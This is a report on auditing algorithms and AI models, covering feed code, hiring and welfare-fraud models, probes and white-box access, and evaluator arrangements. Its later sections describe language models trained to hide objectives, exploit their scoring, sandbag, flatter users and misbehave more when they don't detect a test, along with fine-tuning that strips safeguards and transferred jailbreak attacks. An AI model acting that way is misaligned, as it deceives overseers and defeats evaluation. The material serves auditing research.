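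Outside researchers have more freedom to choose the treatment, which may explain part of the apparent conflict between the results. Facebook had used an algorithmic feed for years, so every participant in Meta's chronological feed experiment started with one, and the experiment could test only the effect of switching it off. On X, Gauthier's team could test switching the algorithm both on and off. They found an effect only when people switched it on, so Meta's null result is what one would expect from their findings. To test the effect of switching it on, Meta would probably have to randomise new Facebook users before they had seen the algorithm, and Nyhan and colleagues call for experiments on new users.

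Both kinds of experiment miss effects that appear only when the whole platform changes. If a few thousand people get a calmer feed, politicians and publishers will keep writing angry posts for the millions whose feeds still promote them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about Guess's study. A provider, unlike an outsider with a browser extension, could get closer to measuring these effects by changing the feed for entire towns or countries and comparing them with others.

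Nobody outside Meta can repeat the 2020 experiments exactly. An outsider could write a browser extension that hides reshared posts on desktop computers, if Facebook tolerated it. But the experiment on posts from like-minded sources used Facebook's private estimates of each user's politics and altered feeds on the company's servers. Even Meta couldn't recreate the election, and it probably couldn't recreate the exact feed of autumn 2020.

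Other researchers can check some of the analysis for statistical mistakes or try different assumptions, because the project deposited de-identified data in an academic archive. But they have to start from data that Meta's code had already processed, so an error made before that point could go undetected in every re-analysis.

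## What do source code, documents and staff interviews add?

An experiment can show that a feed raises one party's share of posts, but an auditor needs source code, design documents or conversations with staff to learn what the feed's designers wanted the ranking model to predict. These sources make up most of what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access.

### From documents to tests

When a system has learned its behaviour from data, inside information mainly helps the auditor decide what to test:

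- *The objective.* If engineers trained the feed to predict replies, the auditor can check whether it promotes angry posts over calm ones from the same party.
- *The training data.* If all of it comes from one country, the auditor should test users elsewhere.
- *Thresholds.* If a filter removes every post with a spam score above 0.8, the auditor can look at posts scoring just above and below that to see whom the cut-off affects.
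- *Deployment settings.* These show which version each group of users gets, so the auditor doesn't waste time on one that the provider has switched off.
- *Earlier internal tests.* These can reveal known faults, or that nobody ever looked for a fault.

Choosing tests well also reduces false alarms. An auditor who tests 20 traits at the usual 5% significance level should expect one apparent effect even if none of the traits matters. If the code shows that the model receives only four of the traits, testing only those cuts the expected number of false alarms to 0.2. The other traits may still be worth testing later, since a model that never receives a user's race can infer a lot about it from a postcode.

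Code alone seldom tells an auditor what a learned system will do, because much of the behaviour depends on numbers stored elsewhere. In X's published code, a ranking model predicts the probability *p*ₖ(*x*) that a user will respond to post *x* in each of 15 ways, such as liking it or replying. The post's base score is

*s*(*x*) = *w*₁*p*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*p*₂(*x*) + … + *w*₁₅*p*₁₅(*x*),

where each weight *w*ₖ sets how much that response counts. The formula is public, but the model that produces the probabilities is not, and every weight in the published code is zero by default. With those defaults, every post would get a base score of zero.

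Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and another has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If likes and replies count equally, the first post scores higher, 0.11 to 0.07. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, as in the 2023 report on X's ranking, the second scores higher, 0.85 to 0.37. An auditor with the formula but not the weights can't tell which post the user will see first.

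### Tracing X's feed backwards

Reading all 615,000 or so lines of X's code would take too long, so Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished timeline and worked backwards. They used X's public statements to choose which components to inspect, such as paid verification and Grok, X's language model, which appeared in the ranking code in a 2025 update. They followed each signal back through the code until they found its source or reached the end of the published code.

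Bekavac and Mayer also checked that the current timeline still uses each component, because X leaves old code in place. This check prevented some serious mistakes. In March 2023, X's code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 release does not run this boost, although its ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status. The old code also refers to 36 settings that are missing from the release, which they would otherwise have reported as gaps in the current system.

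They sorted the components into four classes:

| Class | What the auditor can see | Example from X's feed |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The rule and its values | Posts older than 48 hours are ineligible for ranking |
| II: parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values X uses | A lower score for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III: interface only | A request to an outside service or model, and the kind of answer it returns | Grok's labels for each post |
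| IV: opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts |

A single post can depend on several classes. For example, the feed might be considering a reply by an author with a blue checkmark for a viewer who doesn't follow that author. The auditor can confirm that the reply must be less than 48 hours old. Services outside the release supply the checkmark status and predict how the viewer will respond. The code then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, leaving about 56% of the original score. X can override both factors, so the 56% applies only to the default settings.

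Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, where code on the live path depends on something missing from the release. The missing items include the main ranking model, the weights X actually uses, the definitions of Grok's labels, and the switches that determine which components run.

Bekavac and Mayer traced the feed back to an index of "evergreen" posts, which X selects for extra routes into the pool of candidates. The index groups these posts by users' interests. The code builds it from a table in X's internal database, but the release doesn't include the program that fills the table, so an auditor can't tell who or what chooses the posts, or by what criteria. If the table favoured one party and the feed drew on it, the feed could lean that way even if all the published code treated the parties alike. An auditor would probably learn more from a sample of the table's contents than from another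 thousand lines of code.

### What Grok changed

Adding Grok made the feed harder to audit. For its 2023 abuse detector, X published the training code and the eight categories of abuse, though not the learned weights. In the 2025 code, Grok attaches 13 pieces of information to each post, including whether it is spam, violent or low-quality. Filters and the ranking model use some of this information. An auditor can see what happens to a post that Grok marks as spam, but not what Grok counts as spam.

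The release has this layer switched off by default. X had announced that Grok would play a larger part in recommendations, but the code can't show how much Grok affected the feed.

Publishing Grok's prompts and weights would only partly solve the problem, since a language model may label the same post differently on a second run. But X's system stores the labels it generates, so an auditor who obtained them could at least check which label led a filter to remove a particular post.

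One label classifies posts as left, right or neutral, so it bears directly on the suspicion of political bias. X's programmers noted in the code that the label is only for metrics and does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, ranking adjustment or model input that used it. But if X turns on the logging, the code can record how many posts of each kind the feed served to each user. The release doesn't show whether X does so or what it uses the counts for. If the counts exist, they are close to the record that an auditor of the feed would most want.

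The code audit can't establish whether X's feed favours one party, but it lets auditors make much more precise requests. For example, now that auditors know the ranking model receives the author's checkmark status, they can ask X to score the same posts with that status switched on and off. Imana and colleagues proposed this kind of query for job adverts.

The findings may already be out of date. X published a rewritten version of its recommender code in January 2026. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse it because X's help pages still referred to the older version. Auditors would also need to prove that either version matches the code X runs.

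### The pymetrics audit

An audit can go further when the company cooperates. In summer 2020, computer scientists at Northeastern University examined pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. Its models recommend applicants who play similarly to a client's best employees. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the audit.

They tested pymetrics' claim that every model it deployed had first passed the *four-fifths rule*, a guideline that US regulators use to spot possible discrimination in hiring. The rule compares the pass rates of different groups:

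impact ratio = lowest group's pass rate / highest group's pass rate.

A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. If 40% of men and 30% of women pass, the ratio is 0.75 and the test fails. The result can depend on where the company sets the pass mark. For this reason, pymetrics said, it checked each model at two pass marks, which let through roughly the top half and the top 30% of scores.

The auditors spent a day with pymetrics staff, who explained and demonstrated how they built models. They also received internal manuals, the source code, the working files from seven completed client projects, and the full data for one of those projects. The auditors did their analysis on a computer system that pymetrics supplied, but they didn't tell the company what they planned to test.

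The code calculated the ratios correctly, and the models did not use applicants' race or gender as inputs. The auditors then posed as a client who wanted a biased model and fed the system manipulated data about the client's employees, but they never got a biased model past the checks.

Reading the code also led the auditors to a check that an outsider probably wouldn't have thought of. When a player skipped part of a game, the software filled the gap with the median value for all players. The auditors found that some groups had more missing values than others, which could have distorted the fairness test. They filled the gaps in other ways and recalculated the ratios, and the model still passed.

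Staff interviews and written procedures revealed a safeguard that wasn't in the code. The software let employees deploy a model without testing it, but a second data scientist had to review a checklist of more than 100 questions before release. If the auditors had read only the code, they would have seen a serious gap, though they still needed the code to check whether the calculations were right.

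Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, within the limits they had agreed.

### Who paid, and what the audit left out

pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university. The contract that Northeastern University signed set the price at $104,465, in three instalments. The auditors received all the money before they delivered their findings, so payment could not depend on the result. (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, describe the payments in their summary as "up-front", which is not quite what the contract provided.)

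The contract gave pymetrics 30 days to read any publication before it came out. The company could ask the auditors to remove proprietary information and to describe any fixes it had made, but it could not edit or block the findings. At the company's request, the auditors published their final report without a section on how it trains models. Wilson writes in *Algorithm Audits* that, before seeing the code, he had to promise not to work for a competitor. Four pymetrics employees, including its chief executive, are co-authors of the 2021 paper. They contributed to the paper's background, design and discussion but, according to the auditors, did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

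These terms gave the auditors a good deal of freedom to report what they found, but the audit's scope was narrow. They had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule and not to test combined groups, such as Black women. They also did not examine the company's annual checks on models already in use, or whether the games predict how well people do the job. Wilson told HR Brew that he didn't feel qualified to judge whether the games do (*What does an "audit" for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?*, 2022). In the same article, Ryan Carrier, who runs the audit-certification group ForHumanity, dismissed such reports as "a consulting gig" because no independent standards govern them.

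Later evidence shows why the scope mattered. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.2 million real applications that pymetrics had screened between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Pooling jobs can hide discrimination even when the overall ratio looks fine. For example, if a company recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its overall rates for men and women could still be equal.

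The researchers also examined each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 82 (10.6%) had an impact ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap. Those 82 positions received about 26% of all applications from Black people. The impact ratio for Black women fell below that threshold in 8.5% of positions, but these received 44% of applications from Black women.

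This doesn't contradict the 2020 audit, which covered only the tests that pymetrics ran before deployment. Those tests used a reference group of people who had played the games before, and applicants for a particular job can differ from that group. An impact ratio below 0.8 also does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, and most applicants had not stated their race. But the 2020 auditors had excluded the data that would have revealed the problem, so employers should not have taken the pass as evidence that pymetrics' models were fair in use.

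### Audits from documents

Some auditors work mainly from documents and interviews. HireVue, another hiring company, commissioned consultants who reviewed documents, tried its games as candidates would and interviewed people who dealt with the system. HR Brew reports that they listed possible problems for the company to address. Interviews can also show which questions a company has yet to answer. At the time of the audit, HireVue was still testing whether applicants' accents affected their scores in video interviews. But an auditor needs data to measure any such effect.

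Austria's public employment service developed a model to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of it by Allhutter and colleagues as an example of research with access only to documentation. The documents showed that the model took account of gender and age, and that being a woman lowered the predicted chance. This is strong evidence about a design choice, which a sock puppet could not have provided. But with documents alone, the researchers could not run the model on real jobseekers and count how many women it would have put at a disadvantage.

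### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom in the Netherlands, sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests to public bodies in a dozen countries about systems that score benefit claimants. Only Rotterdam handed over its model. Between 2017 and 2021, the city had used it to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their predicted risk of fraud, and each year it investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores.

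Lighthouse Reports obtained the material in stages, and each one allowed the journalists to answer different questions:

| What they obtained | What they could learn |
|---|---|
| Training code, a list of inputs, performance evaluations and a staff handbook | What the model used, how accurate the city thought it was, and which checks the city had written |
| The trained model | The risk score for any invented person |
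| The training data | Which groups received high scores, and how far a single trait such as gender was responsible |

The code and documents already showed that the model used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, and counted honest mistakes as fraud. In the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better than choosing people at random. For example, if random checks found violations in 20 of every 100 cases, checks based on the model would find 30, and the other 70 people would be investigated for nothing.

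The code also included a test for whether the model flagged some groups too often. The handbook didn't mention this test, and the city confirmed that it had not used the test. An auditor who had read only the code might have wrongly concluded that Rotterdam had this safeguard in place.

The list ranked the inputs by importance but didn't show how each one would affect the result for a particular person. The model combined 500 decision trees, each using up to nine questions, so the effect of one answer could depend on many others, and the journalists needed to run the model to see it.

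The journalists got the training data by accident. Rotterdam had refused to release it on privacy grounds and sent charts of each variable instead, but the file containing the charts also held the real records, without names or postcodes. They kept the data for their analysis and decided to delete it after publication.

They ran two kinds of test. Let *d* = 1 if the model rates someone as high-risk, let *G* be the person's gender, and let *C* be all their other characteristics. The simpler test asks whether women and men are equally likely to get a high-risk rating:

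P(*d* = 1 | *G* = woman) = P(*d* = 1 | *G* = man).

The other test asks whether this holds for people who are otherwise identical:

P(*d* = 1 | *G* = woman, *C* = *c*) = P(*d* = 1 | *G* = man, *C* = *c*).

To run the second test, the journalists made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one copy to a woman and everyone in the other to a man, and scored both. In an invented example, the model rates 15% of the women and 8% of the men in the original data as high-risk, but 11% of the all-women copy and 9.5% of the all-men copy. Changing gender alone shifts the rate by 1.5 percentage points, so most of the original 7-point gap comes from other differences between the women and men in the data.

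Interviews helped the journalists choose which combinations of traits to test. They spoke to more than a dozen people who had been through fraud investigations and used their accounts to create profiles, such as a mother struggling to pay her bills. The model gave higher scores to parents, women, young people and people who spoke little Dutch, among others.

The training data contained only people the city had already investigated, who were not typical of welfare recipients. Rotterdam also refused, on privacy grounds, to release data showing whether the people with high scores had committed fraud. The journalists could therefore show that the model gave women higher scores, but not whether investigators found fraud among women more often than among men.

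The investigation also came too late to protect the people the model had ranked. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) points out that the public waited six years after deployment for a full account of how the system worked. By then Rotterdam had stopped using it. According to an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website, the city paused the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors warned that some of its data could bias the results.

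## When does an auditor need to see inside the model?

The journalists who audited Rotterdam's fraud model ran it on profiles of real and invented people to see whom it rated as high-risk. They did not have to study its 500 decision trees one by one. Some researchers think that submitting inputs and reading outputs is enough for most audits, while others think it misses the most dangerous faults, especially in large AI models.

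### What deeper access allows

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities it calculates. Suppose a chatbot gives one particular harmful reply to a question once in 10,000 times on average. An auditor who sees only the replies could ask the question 10,000 times and still have a 37% chance of never getting that one. With access to the probabilities, the auditor could calculate the chance of that reply from a single query by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This works only for wordings the auditor thinks to check.

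An auditor who can read a network's activations, the intermediate values it computes, can train a small model, called a *probe*, to predict from them, for instance, whether the reply is a lie. The auditor can also change the activations while the network runs, which is called *steering*, and see how the reply changes.

*Gradients.* A gradient shows how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. With queries alone, the auditor has to estimate this one input at a time:

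∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ ≈ [*f*(*x* with *x*ᵢ raised by *h*) − *f*(*x*)] / *h*.

An auditor who can only query a model can estimate how much each input affects its output by changing the inputs slightly, one at a time. For a model with 300 inputs, this takes 301 queries per person, including one with the original values. The method usually fails if the model returns only a yes or no, because a small change seldom flips the decision. With access to the parameters, software can calculate all 300 effects, together called the gradient, in a single backward pass through the network. Auditors also use gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail.

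A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may be unable to, or it may be able to but trained to refuse. To find out which, the auditor can fine-tune it (retrain it on a few examples of the forbidden behaviour) and ask again. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples removed almost all of a model's safeguards.

Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. They use "white-box" only for full access to activations and gradients and for fine-tuning with an objective the auditor wrote. Readers of a report that mentions only "grey-box access" therefore can't tell whether the auditor could retrain the model.

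### Are queries enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model is not enough to audit it rigorously. An AI model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and those guesses bias the result. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Queries also can't prove that a model has no fault. As with scraping, a random sample that turns up no faults only puts an upper limit on how often ordinary users are likely to meet one. That limit doesn't apply to attackers, who choose their questions deliberately.

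Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who can only query the model can ask the same question as a conservative and as a liberal and compare the replies. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can also check whether the model represents the user's politics at all. If no probe can distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, the model is unlikely to be treating them differently. That would be stronger evidence than any number of matching replies, but auditors will rarely get it, because a model that understands a conversation will usually represent the user's politics whether or not it is sycophantic.

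They also point out that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who used the gradients of an open model to develop the attack text, then tried the same text on the closed models. This supports their claim that auditors can use gradients to find faults they would miss with queries alone. It also shows that an auditor without access to a model's gradients can sometimes use another model's instead.

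Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, rejected the argument in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She doesn't have to guess which inputs matter, because she uses all the historical data she can get and checks how the system treated real people. She thinks auditors should decide whether something is going wrong and engineers should find the cause. An auditor who was also paid to make repairs would have a reason to find faults that need repairing. She doesn't mind odd reasoning in a model that consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

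For systems that hire, lend or select people for investigation, O'Neil is largely right. Outcomes matter most, both legally and to the people affected, and there are records of them. But her method depends on companies handing over those records, either voluntarily or because a regulator requires it. Although the method is black-box in that she doesn't open the model, it takes much more cooperation than a sock-puppet audit. It also can't be used on an unreleased model, and waiting for outcome data is dangerous when the question is whether a chatbot helps people build weapons.

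Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, take a position between the two. They think every auditor should at least be able to query the finished model. The same training data or code can produce many different models, so an auditor can't tell for certain from either how the final model behaves. Whether the auditor needs more access depends on the claim being tested.

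To make this precise, they treat an audit as a statistical test. They express a rule as a quantity *g*(*f*) that is zero or less if the model *f* complies. If a rule allows the selection rates of two groups to differ by at most *η*, then

*g*(*f*) = |E[*f*(*x*) | group 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | group 2]| − *η*.

An auditor can test a fairness criterion that depends only on outputs and group membership by querying the model with a realistic set of applicants. Cen and Alur reach the same conclusion about New York City's law on hiring tools, because the law concerns a tool's effects and not how it works. Checking a claim that a model has "unlearned" somebody's data may require further knowledge of the model. Checking a claim about the developer's intentions requires evidence from outside the model.

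The test also has to start from a presumption of compliance or violation, which affects how much data the provider wants to share. Suppose the rule allows a gap of 5 percentage points, and a tool selects 40% of one group and 30% of the other. With 100 applicants per group, the margin of error (one standard error) is about 7 points, so an auditor who must presume compliance can't show a violation. With 2,000 per group, it is 1.5 points, and the violation is clear. A provider presumed to comply therefore benefits from releasing as little data as possible. If the auditor had to presume a violation instead, a provider with a fair tool would want to release more. Cen and Alur note that New York requires "statistically significant" audits without stating the presumption, although a test can produce significant evidence only against its presumption.

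### Planted flaws in medical models

A recent experiment supports O'Neil for small models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used records from a large stroke trial to train eight models that predict death or disability from 25 facts about a patient. They then made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had an implausible jump in risk, for example above a certain age.

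The auditor was the language model GPT-6 Astra, which could run calculations and query the models but wasn't told that anyone had planted flaws. It audited each copy three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A simple script found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing what kinds of flaw to look for.

GPT-6 Astra was much worse at avoiding false alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these existed in the model but were too small to count, while 15% of the 1,089 weren't there.

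Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two neural networks without planted flaws. Its description then reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the networks' outputs, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. Liu and Yang didn't test whether the weights would have helped it find flaws or avoid false alarms.

These models were easy to audit because they had only 25 inputs, the auditor could run as many queries as time allowed, and each query returned a patient's exact risk score. A system that returned only "high risk" or "low risk" would have revealed less. A chatbot accepts any text, so the same approach can't cover its possible inputs nearly as well.

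### Varying access, data and compute

Goyal and colleagues wanted to know how much access is worth compared with the other things an auditor might ask for. They trained probes to carry out three audits and varied three resources:

- *Access* started with the model's answer alone. The next level added scores, and further levels added the network's hidden layers one by one, from the layer nearest the output back towards the input.
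- *Data* was the number of queries or transcripts the auditor had from each model.
- *Compute* was the size of the probe, measured in parameters.

Every combination of resources was tested 64 times with different random choices. If two combinations give equally good audits, the auditor can trade one resource for another, for example by accepting less access in return for more queries.

| | Fairness gap | Substituted answers | Lies |
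|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How large is the gap between two groups in the model's average prediction? | Does the reported answer belong to this query or to another one? | Did the model lie in its reply? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
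| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |

Access made little difference for fairness gaps, reducing the average error by 1 to 3 percentage points. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points, at least for probes with 10,000 parameters or more, and larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 points.

This is to be expected, because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers. If a model's answer is yes for about half of each group and the auditor divides *n* queries equally between the groups, the standard error of a simple comparison is about 1/√*n*, which is 50 percentage points with 4 queries and 10 points with 100. Seeing inside the model doesn't change this error. The benefit of larger probes may be partly a product of the method, because the probe had to learn from examples how to subtract one average from another, which a human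 auditor can do with almost no computing.

Detecting substituted answers was different. In this test, the developer received a query about one person and returned the model's answer for a similar person who got the opposite decision. Goyal and colleagues measured success with the *AUROC*, which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen substituted answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

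When the probe saw only the model's yes or no, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe, because a "yes" looks the same whichever person it belongs to. On average, adding the score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps details about the person that later layers discard. Even with everything visible, the AUROC averaged only about 0.69. The developer in this experiment passed on the real activations for the substituted person, and a developer who also forged the activations would be harder to catch.

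For lies, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts in which a language model judged whether a statement was true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. The main results, averaged over the four models, were:

| What the auditor had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
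| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer therefore helped slightly more than having 30 times as much data. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less to the AUROC, so an auditor who can negotiate for only that layer would lose little. These figures are averages, and the models differed widely. From the reply text alone, the AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral, and for Mistral more data could make up for the missing layers.

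The test probably exaggerates how much an auditor without access would miss. The probe's text input was little more than a scrambled count of words. A person who read the reply and looked up the facts would catch most of these lies, because each lie in the dataset is a wrong answer to a question with a known answer. The result matters more for claims that an auditor can't look up, such as a model's statement that it doesn't know something.

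The probes were poor at detecting that kind of lie. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on to 0.67 on new types. In one new test, a model changed its usual answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose, and the AUROC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. More transcripts usually made performance on new lies slightly worse, and more access did the same for some types. The probes had probably learned to recognise a model following an instruction to lie. An auditor worried about a model that lies without being instructed to has no labelled examples to train on, so 0.67 is a better guide to what probes can do than 0.98.

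### Games with hidden behaviour

Goyal's probes were built to detect a known target. In an *auditing game*, by contrast, researchers secretly train a model to behave badly, and auditors have to find out what is wrong with it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model that had learned to exploit its scoring system and hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues add that the fourth, which could only query the model through an API, did not.

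With only four teams, this result is weak evidence for white-box access, although people often cite it. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the API. That team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. The teams with deeper access also got the training data, so we can't separate the benefit of seeing inside the model from the benefit of reading that data. The same people can't play again because they now know the answer.

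Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. The agent (Claude Haiku 4.5) investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

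With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts. Some of these prompts began the audited model's reply for it, or gave it plain text to continue outside the chat format. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but on models with the strongest training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. Steering the model towards honesty cut success to 22.3% overall, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have.

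More access did not always give a better audit in this experiment, but it tested one fairly weak agent that often used its tools badly. In one case, a tool that read activations pointed to "competitive programming" in a model that cheated on coding tests, and the agent still asked only general questions about code. A better investigator might have got more from the same clue. Public chat services also don't always let users write the start of the model's reply, so even the "black-box" tools that did best may need the provider's help.

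*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives more support to those who want deeper access. It describes a game about *sandbagging*, where a model hides how capable it is, run by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. It trained two of them to do badly on some tests on purpose, by imitating a weaker model, and gave the honest models odd habits to make them look suspicious.

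The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly, fewer than the two or three expected from tossing a coin. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three honest models. The probes did better than reading transcripts, but habits such as overusing double negatives also triggered them.

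The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. For a safety test, though, what a model can do matters more than whether it was hiding its ability, and fine-tuning showed what these models could do. The sandbaggers in this game were artificial, and a model that sandbagged on its own might resist the training. With one team of auditors and so few models, Taylor and colleagues don't estimate how often the method would work.

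### What outside evaluators get

Companies that build the most capable AI models often let outsiders test them for dangerous abilities before release. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for these tests:

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training; the model's written reasoning | System prompt, list of safety measures | Minor updates and low-risk models |
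| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities and the verdicts of safety filters | Detailed methods of the company's own tests | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and fine-tuning with the evaluator's own objective | Full internal test reports, detailed contents of the training data | When the decision to release depends on the result |

Evaluators would get at least 20 working days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3. AL1 counts as black-box access, but it goes well beyond public access because evaluators can query a version of the model that has had no safety training.

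In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that developers had sometimes granted parts of AL2, such as fine-tuning or token probabilities. They knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes a typical arrangement: the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested early versions of an Anthropic model through an API. The two groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

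In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), Apollo Research argues that auditors need more access to models, mainly because recent models can often detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, Apollo edited the model's written reasoning. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

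The problem is worse if the model recognises a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined its model Mythos Preview using probes and a tool that translates activations into words, and found signs of unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases. The model mentioned being tested in only 0.8%. An evaluator who could read only the model's reasoning would have missed most of the cases of unspoken awareness.

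Apollo wants evaluators to have access to activations, fine-tuning and the steering tools that developers use to make a model believe it is not being tested. It also argues that outside evaluators should by default have the same access as the company's own testers. Apollo has an interest in this because evaluating models is its business. The figures for Mythos Preview come from the developer, and probes can fail, as they did in the sandbagging game. But the o3 experiment is good evidence that ordinary queries can make a model look safer than it is. That experiment required only the ability to edit the model's reasoning, which is much less than full white-box access.

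Several leading AI companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had started work on these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, though Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

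OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements do not give them the full employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

"Employee-like" access doesn't correspond to any of Charnock's levels, because what employees can see depends on their jobs. Many could read internal test reports without being able to compute a gradient. The main advantage of this access may be timing. Evaluators used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before release. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary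 for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so even full white-box access to the final version would have come too late.

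## Can a cooperating provider mislead its auditor?

A provider that cooperates with an audit usually knows who the auditor is, when the test will take place and what it will measure. It also produces much of the evidence. It can mislead the auditor by handing over only the records that make it look good, or by running a system that treats the auditor differently from ordinary users. Researchers call it *fairwashing* when a provider makes an unfair system look fair. Faults in the evidence can also be unintentional, as when Facebook left half of its American users out of a research dataset.

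Intent is hard to prove from the data alone. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) lists the Facebook dataset among its examples of platforms behaving differently under audit, although that error made Facebook look worse. The best-documented case of deliberate deception comes from the car industry.

### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche sold about 590,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned on the full emissions controls only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

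Volkswagen's software could recognise an emissions test because every test followed the same procedure. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure.

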